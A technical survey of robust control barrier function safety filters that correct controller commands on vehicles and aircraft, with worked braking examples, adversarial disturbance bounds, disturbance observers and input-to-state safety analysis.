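# Robust control barrier function safety filters against bounded adversarial disturbances

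## How a safety filter corrects a controller's commands

A safety filter checks a controller's commands in real time and changes those that would lead to an unsafe state. It sits between the controller, which may be a human pilot, an autopilot or a trained neural network, and the actuators that move the vehicle. Many current designs use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the vehicle's position, speed and other quantities that is non-negative where the vehicle is safe. The filter limits how fast this function may fall. Robust versions keep the vehicle safe against every disturbance up to an assumed size, including those an opponent chooses. However, assuming a larger disturbance makes the filter forbid more harmless states and commands, which control engineers call conservatism. In air combat, where aircraft manoeuvre close to their limits, conservatism may determine whether a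 filter is worth using.

AI agents already fly fighter aircraft in tests. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 while a human pilot on board could take back control with a switch. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April AI agents flew another modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, through 27 interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who manages the DARPA programme, said that many hard questions remain about how well such agents would perform in real warfare and how far they could be trusted.

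### Why an unverified controller may fly

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements. In commercial aviation, an aircraft must satisfy strict safety constraints under any failure more likely than about one in a billion. A large neural network is often too complex to verify to that standard.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid the problem by splitting the control system in two. A primary controller of any complexity pursues the mission, while a separate module enforces the safety limits and can override any command. Only the module needs the rigorous proof, so verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining the network.

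The F-16 fleet already carries a module of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS did this without modeling how the pilot makes decisions, and a safety filter can likewise correct a neural network's commands without modeling how the network produces them.

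The module itself must still be correct, a problem Hobbs and colleagues summarize as "who checks the checker?" Simple switching logic and preplanned manoeuvres make correctness easier to establish, and for filters built on CBFs, a mathematical proof provides much of the assurance. But the proof applies to a model of the vehicle, and real vehicles differ from their models. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a filter to justify flying a primary controller in which nobody has any confidence.

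### The safe set and the barrier condition

The state x of a vehicle is the list of numbers that describe its motion at a given moment, such as position, heading and speed. The control input u is what the actuators apply, for instance thrust or braking. A model of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

gives the rate at which the state changes. The term f describes how the vehicle moves without any input, and g describes how strongly each input acts on it. The largest force, acceleration or turn rate that the controls can produce is the vehicle's control authority.

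A vehicle can satisfy a safety constraint, such as "do not touch the wall", even when it can no longer avoid violating it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but which no driver could stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the filter can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Engineers describe this set with a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. A controller makes the set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it for all later time.

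In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found the test for forward invariance. Wherever h = 0, its rate of change ḣ must be zero or positive. As a rule for a filter this is awkward, since it applies only on the edge itself, which has no thickness. Some early methods therefore demanded ḣ ≥ 0 at every state, so that a vehicle could never give up any safety margin it happened to have. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the milder condition that is now standard:

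ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but the maximum permitted rate falls as h falls and reaches zero on the edge of the safe set. A function h is a CBF if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can deliver at least one input that meets the condition. Ames and colleagues show that for a closed and bounded set, with a regularity assumption on its edge, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If any controller can keep the system in the set, then h is a CBF for some α. A particular choice of α can still rule out useful commands.

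At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the nominal command u_nom, meaning what the pilot or learned controller asks for, it finds the permitted command closest to it:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all inputs u that the actuators can produce

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side of the constraint is ḣ again, split into the part due to the vehicle's own motion (L_f h) and the part due to the input (L_g h times u). Since the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a related filter on an electric motor that needed a new command every 150 microseconds, and its slowest computation took about 28 microseconds. When the nominal command already satisfies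 the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Take a vehicle that heads straight for a wall at v = 100 m/s and can brake at up to 50 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 50) = 100 m to stop. At distance d from the wall, define

h = d − v²/100

which is the distance that would be left over after full braking. Let u be the acceleration towards the wall, so that full braking is u = −50. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives

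ḣ = −v(1 + u/50)

Under full braking ḣ is zero, because the stopping distance then falls exactly as fast as the vehicle uses up road. Choose α(h) = h, with distance in metres and time in seconds. The barrier condition becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

u ≤ 50(h/v − 1)

Suppose the nominal command is to hold speed, u_nom = 0. At 300 m the margin h is 200 m and the ceiling is +50 m/s², so the filter passes the command unchanged. At 120 m the margin is 20 m and the ceiling is −40 m/s², so the filter commands −40 m/s², the permitted value closest to u_nom. At 100 m the margin is zero and only full braking is permitted.

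*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that replaces the optimisation when there is one constraint and the input limits do not bind. The formula takes the amount by which the nominal command violates the constraint and divides it by the effect of the input on h. At 120 m the violation is 100 − 20 = 80 and each m/s² of braking reduces it by v/50 = 2, so the correction is again 80/2 = 40 m/s² of braking.

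All three figures are for a vehicle moving at 100 m/s. If the filter had been running from the start, the vehicle would have begun braking gently at 200 m, where the ceiling crosses zero, and would have passed 120 m at a little under 90 m/s with its brakes at about half strength.

The function α determines when the correction starts. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter would already start slowing the vehicle at 300 m, while with α(h) = 5h it would start at 120 m and brake much harder. Wabersich and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their filter, in which one parameter shifts the correction from late and abrupt to early and damped. They recommend the early setting for vehicles with slow actuators or noisy sensors. Under the old requirement ḣ ≥ 0, the filter would apply full braking at 300 m and stop the vehicle 200 m short of the wall.

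The distance d cannot itself serve as h, because ḋ = −v contains no input, so braking has no immediate effect on it. More generally, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that when control authority is limited, a geometric limit alone does not guarantee that any input can prevent a later violation. A usable h must therefore account for how hard the vehicle can brake. Deriving one takes a few lines of algebra for a vehicle on a straight line, but Wang and colleagues note that no universal method exists, and that valid CBFs often describe a smaller safe set than the largest possible one. The filter is therefore often conservative even before it accounts for disturbances.

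### Switching and continuous correction

A switching filter works differently. It passes commands unchanged until the last safe moment and then hands control to a backup controller, a fixed manoeuvre that reliably brings the vehicle to a safe condition. Hobbs and colleagues place such filters under the name Simplex architecture and call the optimising kind active set invariance filters. In the wall example the backup controller is full braking, and the two filters give these accelerations when the nominal command is to hold 100 m/s:

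| Distance to wall | Margin h | CBF filter, α(h) = h | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 200 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 120 m | 20 m | −40 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 100 m | 0 m | −50 m/s² | −50 m/s² |

A digital switching filter has to predict where the nominal command would put the vehicle at the next check, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. The filter accepts the command only if the predicted state is safe. If it updates ten times a second, the vehicle covers 10 m between checks, so at 105 m the filter would predict 95 m, reject the command and brake.

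Kim and colleagues compare filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a filter leaves the nominal command alone. In the example at 100 m/s, the switching filter is inactive everywhere beyond 100 m (ignoring the delay between checks) and the CBF filter only beyond 200 m. By this measure switching is less restrictive, but its output can change abruptly. When the primary controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the output can jump back and forth between nominal and backup commands, a problem called chatter. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and alarmed passengers among the results. In a fight, it also matters to the pilot that a switching filter takes away all control at once, whereas a CBF filter removes only the part of the command that breaks the condition.

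Some designs fall between the two. The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mixes the nominal command with a backup manoeuvre, shifting the proportions smoothly as the aircraft nears a limit. Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish filters by how they detect danger. An explicit filter evaluates a safe set computed in advance, while an implicit filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it ends safely. Auto GCAS is an implicit filter. It also latches, which means that once it starts a recovery, it keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Latching is one way to avoid chatter.

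Simulating a backup manoeuvre spares the designer a hard computation but introduces its own conservatism. The filter tests whether the backup would work, though it often matters more whether the nominal command would. For example, it may override a pilot's command because a straight pull-up from the same position would fail, even though the aircraft could escape by turning. Kim and colleagues show that a switching filter can stay inactive in more states if it searches for the latest safe moment to switch instead of testing only the next time step.

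Too much intervention can also defeat the filter's purpose. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery starting within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment would not annoy an alert pilot. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

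### Where an adversary can enter

So far the vehicle has moved exactly as its model predicts. To drop that assumption, engineers add a disturbance w:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

The controller chooses u, and something outside its control chooses w. An adversary can get into this equation, or around it, by several routes.

The most direct disturbance is a force on the vehicle. A gust, the wake of another aircraft or damage to a control surface adds an acceleration that the filter did not command. In the wall example, a push from behind makes the vehicle slow down less quickly, so 100 m is no longer enough to stop.

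The state includes the motion of other vehicles. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from a lead aircraft, so the state lists the positions and velocities of both. In one of their simulations, two vehicles cooperate to avoid a collision, and the filter's backup manoeuvre steers both of them apart. If the other vehicle is an opponent, the filter can't control it. The opponent's acceleration then moves from the control input u to the disturbance w, and the filter must find a command for its own vehicle that is safe whatever the opponent does.

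Measurement errors affect the filter's estimate of the motion rather than the motion itself. If a spoofed range sensor always reads 20 m too long, the filter will correctly calculate safe commands for a wall 20 m behind the real one. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) sets a stricter requirement, that the command be safe for every true state consistent with the estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined this idea with backup manoeuvres in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and tested it on a Segway that located itself by stereo camera. A deliberate attack is harder to handle than noise because the false reading can be large. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) relies on spare sensors, and in its tests the filter kept a drone out of unsafe regions while an attacker controlled one of two sensor units.

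*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) converts an error in the state estimate into an equivalent error in the applied command, which can then be treated much like an external force on the vehicle. The safety guarantee still holds for the original safe set when errors are small, but only for an inflated set when they are larger. The conversion depends on how sharply the controller reacts to small changes in the state, so a very aggressive filter can amplify the effect of measurement errors.

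Commands from a reckless pilot or a faulty learned controller pass through the filter before they reach the vehicle, so they don't count as disturbances. In the quadratic program, u_nom appears only in the objective, never in the constraint, so any value of it leads to a command that satisfies the barrier condition. Singletary and colleagues report that their filter held its limits on the X-62A even when a pilot deliberately tried to break them. At worst, a hostile pilot can keep the vehicle at the edge of the safe set, where no margin remains if the model is wrong. An attacker who alters commands between the filter and the actuators, however, does create a disturbance.

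### What a bound assumes about an opponent

A robust filter assumes that the size of the disturbance w is at most w̄ at every instant. Within that bound, the disturbance may come from an intelligent opponent who knows the vehicle's state and saves the hardest push for the worst moment. Wabersich and colleagues define a robust invariant set as one where each state has at least one command that keeps the vehicle in the set under every admissible disturbance. Because the same command works against all of these disturbances, the guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the command before responding. It doesn't depend on probability, so it covers a disturbance that occurs once in a million flights as fully as a common one. Wang and colleagues contrast this with stochastic certificates, which guarantee safety only with a certain probability.

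The safety guarantee holds only if the adversary stays within the assumed bound. For a rival aircraft, the bound can come from the limits that its airframe and engine place on turning and acceleration, provided that the estimates of its performance are right. For wind, it comes from weather records. Sensor attacks have no such natural limit, so *Secure Safety Filter* combines a bound on ordinary measurement noise with redundant sensors. The bound must also cover the type of disturbance that the adversary actually causes. For example, a filter designed to tolerate strong gusts has no guarantee against a false altitude reading.

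A designer who knows little about the opponent will tend to set w̄ high. But a filter that assumes an opponent twice as agile as the real one will treat many positions as lost when its own pilot could have escaped from them.

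## Barrier conditions that allow for a known worst-case disturbance

A robust barrier condition limits how fast the margin h may fall while a disturbance w pushes on the vehicle. With g and p in place of g₁ and g₂, the earlier equation of motion reads:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)w, with ‖w‖ ≤ w̄

The function p describes which parts of the state the disturbance w acts on, and how strongly. A gust, for example, changes an aircraft's velocity at once but its position only later, so p has nonzero entries for velocity and zeros for position.

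### The robust condition and its proof

With the disturbance included, the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + L_p h(x)w

The first two terms are the same as in the ordinary condition. The new factor L_p h measures how sensitive the margin is to a push. The filter does not know w when it chooses u, so it assumes the worst. A disturbance does the most harm when it acts at full strength directly against L_p h, and it then lowers ḣ by ‖L_p h‖w̄. The filter therefore requires

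L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − ‖L_p h(x)‖w̄ ≥ −α(h(x))

A function h is a robust CBF if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can deliver at least one command u that meets this condition. The subtracted term does not depend on u, so the constraint stays linear in u and the filter still solves a quadratic program.

*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) states the condition for any closed, bounded and convex set of disturbances. Requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance w in the set imposes infinitely many constraints. Only the worst w at the current state matters, so the filter can account for all these constraints with a single number.

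If the filter meets the condition at every moment, the vehicle stays in the safe set. A disturbance within the bound can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_p h‖w̄, so ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every such disturbance. On the boundary of the safe set, h = 0 and α(0) = 0, so ḣ ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's test for forward invariance. The proof assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary.

Freire and colleagues also prove a converse. If a smooth h describes a closed and bounded set, and some command that varies continuously with the state can always keep the vehicle in that set against every disturbance, then h is a robust CBF for some α. The form of the condition therefore adds little conservatism in principle. Conservatism comes mainly from the choice of h, α and w̄.

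### The wall example with a push from behind

Return to the vehicle that approaches a wall at 100 m/s and can brake at up to 50 m/s². Suppose something can push it towards the wall with up to 10 m/s², a fifth of its braking power. At worst, full braking now slows the vehicle at only 40 m/s², and it needs 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 m to stop. A suitable margin is

h = d − v²/80

For this margin L_p h is −v/40, so the worst push lowers ḣ by 10v/40. With α(h) = h, the robust condition becomes the ceiling

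u ≤ 40h/v − 50

A vehicle moving at a constant 100 m/s starts braking 250 m from the wall instead of 200 m to allow for a push. It must brake fully at 125 m instead of 100 m. If there is no push and the vehicle keeps braking fully, it stops 25 m short of the wall.

### Bounding the disturbance's effect or computing it exactly

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing robust CBFs by how they treat the worst case. Compensation methods subtract a term at least as large as the disturbance's largest possible effect on ḣ. Exact methods keep the minimisation over the disturbance set inside the condition and solve it at each state. Jankovic's 2018 paper *Robust control barrier functions for constrained stabilization of nonlinear systems* is an early statement of the worst-case approach.

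When the designer knows only the size of the disturbance, both approaches give the same condition. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) proves that the norm formula is exact in this case, because a disturbance pointing against the barrier's sensitivity attains the value the formula gives. The approaches differ when the real set of disturbances has another shape, or when the designer uses a crude estimate of the disturbance's effect on the barrier.

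For example, let the disturbance on the vehicle near the wall be at most 6 m/s² along the track and at most 8 m/s² sideways. The possible disturbances form a rectangle, and its corners lie √(6² + 8²) = 10 m/s² from the centre. A compensation method that records only the overall size uses w̄ = 10 and allows for a push of 10 m/s² straight at the wall, which can never occur. The exact minimum over the rectangle is a push of 6 m/s², since sideways forces do not change the distance to the wall. At 100 m/s, the filters compare as follows:

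| What the filter allows for | Full braking at | Braking starts at |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100 m | 200 m |
| Rectangle, exact worst case (6 m/s²) | 114 m | 227 m |
| Circle around the rectangle (10 m/s²) | 125 m | 250 m |

At 120 m, the compensation method classifies the vehicle as already unable to stop in time, although it could still do so under any disturbance in the rectangle. Between 227 m and 250 m, the compensation method also slows the vehicle when the exact method does not intervene.

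A cruder estimate can make the filter much more conservative. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan et al., 2025) subtracts w̄ times a single constant, the barrier function's steepest slope in the permitted region. The constant is easy to compute and safe to use. In the wall example, the slope with respect to speed is v/40, which is 2.5 at 100 m/s and 0.5 at 20 m/s. If the filter used 2.5 everywhere, then at 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall it would require full braking at 50 m/s², instead of the 10 m/s² required with the correct slope.

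Exact methods need a description of the disturbance set that a computer can minimise over quickly. Oh and colleagues name three approaches from the literature:

- **Convex hulls.** The designer lists a few extreme disturbances and assumes that the real one is some mixture of them. Because ḣ is linear in w, the worst case is always one of the extremes, and the filter only has to check the list.
- **Duality.** The filter replaces the minimisation over w with a related maximisation over extra variables. Any feasible choice of those variables gives a valid lower limit on ḣ, so the solver can search for them and for the command at the same time.
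- **Sector bounds.** These describe an actuator that responds to a command more or less strongly than it should. If brakes may deliver 20% less than commanded, the loss is 10 m/s² under full braking but only 2 m/s² when the filter asks for 10. A fixed allowance would subtract 10 m/s² every time.

In one of Fikri's simulations, of a two-wheeled balancing robot, the size of the assumed uncertainty mattered far more than its shape. When the filter was most constrained, it had a range of only 0.007267 N·m of motor torque to choose from. Describing the errors in the robot's model component by component, instead of by overall size, left that range almost unchanged at 0.0072674 N·m. Knowing the actual disturbance and model error would have widened it to 0.054 N·m, more than seven times as much.

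Neither approach can compensate for a badly chosen barrier function h. Oh and colleagues point out that most robust CBFs certify only part of the maximal robust safe set, which contains every state from which some control policy can avoid failure. Both approaches also require explicit equations for the vehicle's dynamics, including how the disturbance affects them.

### When no available command is strong enough

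The robust condition requires a command that outweighs both the vehicle's own motion and the worst disturbance, but with limited control authority, no such command may exist. Suppose a designer keeps the original margin for the wall, h = d − v²/100, and only subtracts the effect of a push of 10 m/s² from the condition. At 110 m from the wall and 100 m/s, the condition then requires braking at 55 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 50. At that speed, the quadratic program has no solution for any margin below 20 m, even though h is still positive and those states are safe under the original theory. Replacing v²/100 with v²/80 solves the problem because the new margin includes the push in the stopping distance.

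The software has to output a command even when none satisfies the barrier condition. A common remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition at a heavy penalty. This keeps the filter running but loses the safety guarantee, often when the vehicle needs it.

Freire and colleagues instead build h from a stabilising controller, which steers the vehicle to rest at a chosen reference point. Their h, the robust dynamic safety margin, measures how close the vehicle would come to any of its limits, including those on its inputs, if this controller took over now and the worst disturbance acted. The reference point becomes part of the state, and the filter chooses both the command and how fast to move the reference point. In every state with a non-negative margin, the filter can fall back on the stabilising controller's command and leave the reference point where it is.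 They prove that this fallback meets the robust condition for a suitable α, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

They give two ways to compute the margin. One uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the stabilising controller reduces. The designer looks for a region around the reference point that is large enough for the controller to hold against the disturbance and small enough to lie within every limit. The other method predicts the path without disturbances and surrounds it with a tube that contains every disturbed path. After a time τ the radius of the tube is

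(c_d/c)(1 − e^(−cτ))w̄

where c is the rate at which the controller pulls neighbouring paths together and c_d measures how strongly the disturbance acts. A controller with a larger c gives a narrower tube, if c_d stays the same.

Simulations compared both robust versions with a similar filter that ignored disturbances. In one test, a point mass had to stay within 0.8 m of the centre while its nominal controller steered it towards 1 m. The control authority was 20 m/s² and the disturbance was at most 2 m/s². The ordinary filter needed its slack variable and slightly exceeded the limit, while both robust filters kept every limit without slack. In the other test, an inverted pendulum had to stay within 12 degrees of vertical. With the ordinary filter, the slack variable spiked about 6.5 seconds into the run and the pendulum exceeded its limit, while both robust filters kept it within the limit.

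The robust filters lost performance as a result. With the point mass, the tube version initially moved as quickly as the ordinary filter but settled farther from the limit than the Lyapunov version, because its tube fitted the constraint poorly. The disturbances were also mild, at 10% of control authority for the point mass and about 4% for the pendulum. The method requires steady conditions that the stabilising controller can hold. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a designer would have to use a condition such as straight and level flight.

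Fikri treats a harder case, in which several safety limits constrain one actuator. The balancing robot has to stay within 0.08 m of its starting point and within 0.25 radians of upright, and a single wheel torque controls both. The torque that brings the robot back towards its starting point can tip it over. Each barrier condition sets either a lower or an upper limit on the torque, as does each motor limit. The filter takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and applies the torque between them that is closest to the nominal command. If the lower limit exceeds the upper, no torque satisfies every condition, and the difference between the two shows by how much the motor falls short.

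The same calculation can help a designer choose a motor. The designer finds the largest torque that the conditions require in each direction over a chosen range of states and disturbance estimates. If these requirements are compatible and the motor can supply the torque, a solution exists everywhere in that range. The test does not show that the robot will stay within the range, so the safety guarantee depends on the robot doing so.

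In the hardest simulation, the motor could deliver 1.18 N·m, and Fikri tried 16 combinations of errors in the model. A robust filter with a fixed disturbance bound had no solution from the first instant, when its lower limit on the torque exceeded its upper limit by 1.5 N·m. Fikri's filter completed all 16 runs safely, but at the worst moment the range of permitted torques shrank to about 0.6% of the motor's limit, which left almost no room for errors outside the assumed uncertainty. When the simulation used the robot's full nonlinear equations, which that uncertainty did not cover, 8 of the 16 runs lost feasibility within about 2.6 seconds.

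### Estimating the disturbance during operation

Fikri's filter succeeded where the fixed bound failed largely because it estimated the disturbance. A disturbance observer compares the vehicle's measured motion with the motion that the model predicts for the applied command, and attributes the difference to the disturbance. The filter then accounts for the estimate ŵ directly and allows a worst case only for the remaining error, which is at most ρ:

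L_f h + L_g h u + L_p h ŵ − ‖L_p h‖ρ ≥ −α(h)

If the estimated disturbance pushes the vehicle away from danger, the L_p h ŵ term is positive and the filter permits more control inputs. The error bound ρ depends on the observer's speed λ and the fastest rate ω at which the disturbance can change. Without model errors, ρ settles at ω/λ once the initial error has died away. In Fikri's hardest test, ω was 65 newtons per second and λ was 120 per second, so ρ was about 0.54 N, while the fixed-bound filter had to allow for 12 N. Model errors add to ρ, and a faster observer does not remove their contribution.

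The small error bound therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the disturbance changes, which an opponent may be able to violate. For example, if a rival aircraft can accelerate sideways at up to 80 m/s² in either direction and takes one second to swing from one extreme to the other, its acceleration changes at 160 m/s² per second. An observer with λ = 10 per second then has an error of up to 16 m/s², far smaller than a fixed bound of 80 m/s². But if the designer had watched only gentle manoeuvres and assumed a quarter of that rate, the filter would allow for an error of 4 m/s² when the real error could reach 16 m/s². An instantaneous reversal would produce an error of 160 m/s², twice what a filter with a fixed bound allows for, because the filter would still be using an estimate from when the rival was turning away. The error would decay within a fraction of a second, but the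 guarantee would not cover that interval.

A faster observer shortens the lag but also amplifies measurement noise, which Fikri's guarantee does not cover. For a rival aircraft, the designer can derive a rate limit from how fast its airframe can roll and pitch, which is safer than basing it on the aircraft's recent behaviour.

Even a perfect estimate of the disturbance removes only part of the fixed bound's conservatism. Suppose an observer near the wall establishes that the current push is zero, to within 1 m/s². At 225 m and 100 m/s, the filter then requires braking at 1 m/s² instead of 10. But the stopping distance is still 125 m, because the push may return while the vehicle is braking. If the designer shortened this distance to 100 m because of the estimate, a later push would carry the vehicle into the wall. Observers can therefore spare the pilot unnecessary corrections, but they cannot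 make the safe set much larger when an adversary may change the push at any time.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, try to avoid assumptions about the size and rate of the disturbance altogether. They tighten the condition by a term that increases with 1/h:

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h)

where β, like α, is an increasing function. As the vehicle nears the edge of the safe set, the added term grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any bounded disturbance. The designer does not need to know the bound in advance. However, the filter may demand an arbitrarily large command near the edge, and the theory places no limit on the input. The formula is also undefined on the edge itself. The suggested remedy is to use 1/(h + σ) with a small constant σ, but choosing σ requires an upper bound on the disturbance's effect.

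Their car-following simulation compared five filters. An ordinary CBF and one with a disturbance observer failed to keep the required gap. A worst-case robust CBF and both versions of the new method kept it. Of these three, the new method's observer version was slightly less conservative than the other two. The observer design that failed did not subtract its estimation error, so its failure shows why the term with ρ is necessary but is little evidence against observers that include it.

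### Learning quantities that stay constant

Adaptive schemes instead reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues consider a model with unknown parameters, such as a drag coefficient, and a disturbance from a known set. The estimator starts with all physically possible parameter values and, after each measurement, discards those that could not have produced the observed motion under any permitted disturbance. The filter subtracts a penalty that depends on the remaining error, so the usable safe set can grow as the vehicle gathers data. The designer can choose the estimation method separately from the filter, as long as the true value stays in the remaining set and each update is limited in size.

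The proof assumes that the true parameters are constant, which is reasonable for an aircraft's own drag over a short flight but not for an opponent's manoeuvres. If the estimator treated the opponent's aggressiveness as a fixed parameter and the opponent flew gently for a minute, the estimator would discard the values that describe hard turns, even though gentle flying does not show how hard an aircraft can turn. The guarantee would then fail when the opponent turned hard. The opponent's choices therefore belong in the disturbance set, which does not shrink as data come in.

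### Errors in the measured state

The conditions so far assume that the filter knows the vehicle's true state. Rahal Nanayakkara, Aaron Ames and Paulo Tabuada relax this assumption in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* without asking the designer how large the measurement error is. As described earlier, they treat an error in the state as an error in the command. Such an error lowers ḣ in proportion to ‖L_g h‖, the sensitivity of the margin to the command, so they add a term that grows with the same quantity:

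L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²

The designer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. A command error of size e can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖e. If e is no larger than γ₁, the first term offsets this loss and the vehicle stays in the original safe set. If e is larger, the second term limits how far the vehicle can leave the set, and this limit loosens gradually as e grows.

If the command changes by at most L for each unit of measurement error in the state, the filter keeps the system in the original safe set for errors up to γ₁/L. For example, if γ₁ is 2 m/s² and the command changes by at most 5 m/s² for each metre of position error, the filter tolerates errors up to 0.4 m.

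In the simulations, the estimation error always made the vehicle look safer than it was, as a spoofing attacker would want. A simulated Segway had to keep its tilt and rotation small. An error of 0.2 in the estimate was enough to make an ordinary CBF fail, but the new filter kept the Segway within the original limits.

The designer can build the filter without knowing the error size, but needs a bound on the error to calculate what the filter guarantees. Without one, the designer can't tell whether the vehicle will stay inside the original safe set or how far outside it might go. The proof that every ordinary CBF also satisfies the stronger condition requires unlimited inputs. For real actuators, the suggested approach is to raise γ₁ and γ₂ from small values until the filter is robust enough or its commands reach the input limits.

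Large constants also make the filter more conservative. In another simulation, a wheeled robot had to follow a winding path that partly left a corridor. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Large constants also increase L, which can even reduce the error that the filter tolerates.

The measurement-robust CBFs described earlier keep the system in the original safe set as long as the measurement error stays within a known bound. If the error is too large, such a function may not exist even where an ordinary CBF does. These CBFs also give no comparable assurance when the error exceeds the bound. In a one-dimensional example where the state started slightly outside the safe set, the measurement-robust filter let the state grow without limit beyond a certain error, while the filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues kept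 it bounded. For a vehicle with a well-characterised sensor, the measurement-robust CBFs give the clearer guarantee. The newer method is more useful when the designer is unsure of the bound and can accept a temporary departure from the safe set.

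## Input-to-state safety: how the guarantee weakens as disturbances grow

A robust filter gives no safety guarantee when the disturbance exceeds its bound w̄. Input-to-state safety instead limits how far the vehicle can leave the safe set, and this limit grows with the size of the disturbance.

Later work builds on the definition from Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. The disturbance w enters through the controls, so the actuators apply u + w:

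ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + w)

Let δ be the largest size that w reaches. The safe set is input-to-state safe if a vehicle that starts in the enlarged set

h(x) ≥ −γ(δ)

always stays in it. The function γ is strictly increasing and γ(0) = 0, so without a disturbance the enlarged set is just the safe set. The definition applies up to some maximum δ. Kolathaya and Ames consider a version without a maximum less interesting, because for a very large disturbance the enlarged set reaches far into the unsafe region.

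An example from the literature shows why an ordinary CBF is not enough. The system ẋ = −x + x²u must keep x at or below 2. It does this with u = 0, so an ordinary filter does not intervene. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, then ẋ = 2 at x = 2, and x grows without limit from there. If the controller adds −x² to its command, x stays at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

### Deriving the limit

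The filter achieves this by demanding an extra margin in the barrier condition. With a linear α(h) = αh, where α is now a positive number, the condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −αh(x) + ‖L_g h(x)‖²/ε

The designer chooses the positive constant ε. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. Kolathaya and Ames multiply by ε instead of dividing, so a large ε in their paper has the same effect as a small one here.

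A disturbance of size δ can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, which leaves

ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ

Completing the square turns the last two terms into

(‖L_g h‖/√ε − √ε δ/2)² − εδ²/4

The square is never negative, so

ḣ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4

If h ever falls to −εδ²/(4α), the right side is zero and h can fall no further. By Nagumo's test, the vehicle therefore always satisfies

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α)

The possible violation grows with the square of the disturbance size δ, so an opponent who doubles the disturbance may drive the vehicle four times as far past the edge of the safe set.

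The proof requires the filter to meet the condition outside the safe set too, since the vehicle may end up there. It also assumes that the actuators can produce any input the condition requires.

The extra margin depends on ‖L_g h‖, the sensitivity of h to the controls. The vehicle can leave the safe set only where this sensitivity is below εδ, because otherwise the margin is large enough to offset the worst disturbance.

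### The cost of a small ε

For the vehicle approaching a wall, the margin h = d − v²/80 assumes that the brakes achieve a net 40 m/s². With α = 1 per second and ε = 0.25, in units of metres and seconds, a push of 10 m/s² towards the wall can drive h down to −0.25 × 10²/4 = −6.25 m, and a push of 20 m/s² can drive it down to −25 m. At high speed, the vehicle may still stop in time if the push ends, because its brakes can deliver 50 m/s². Near standstill, h is the distance left, so −6.25 m means the vehicle has hit the wall.

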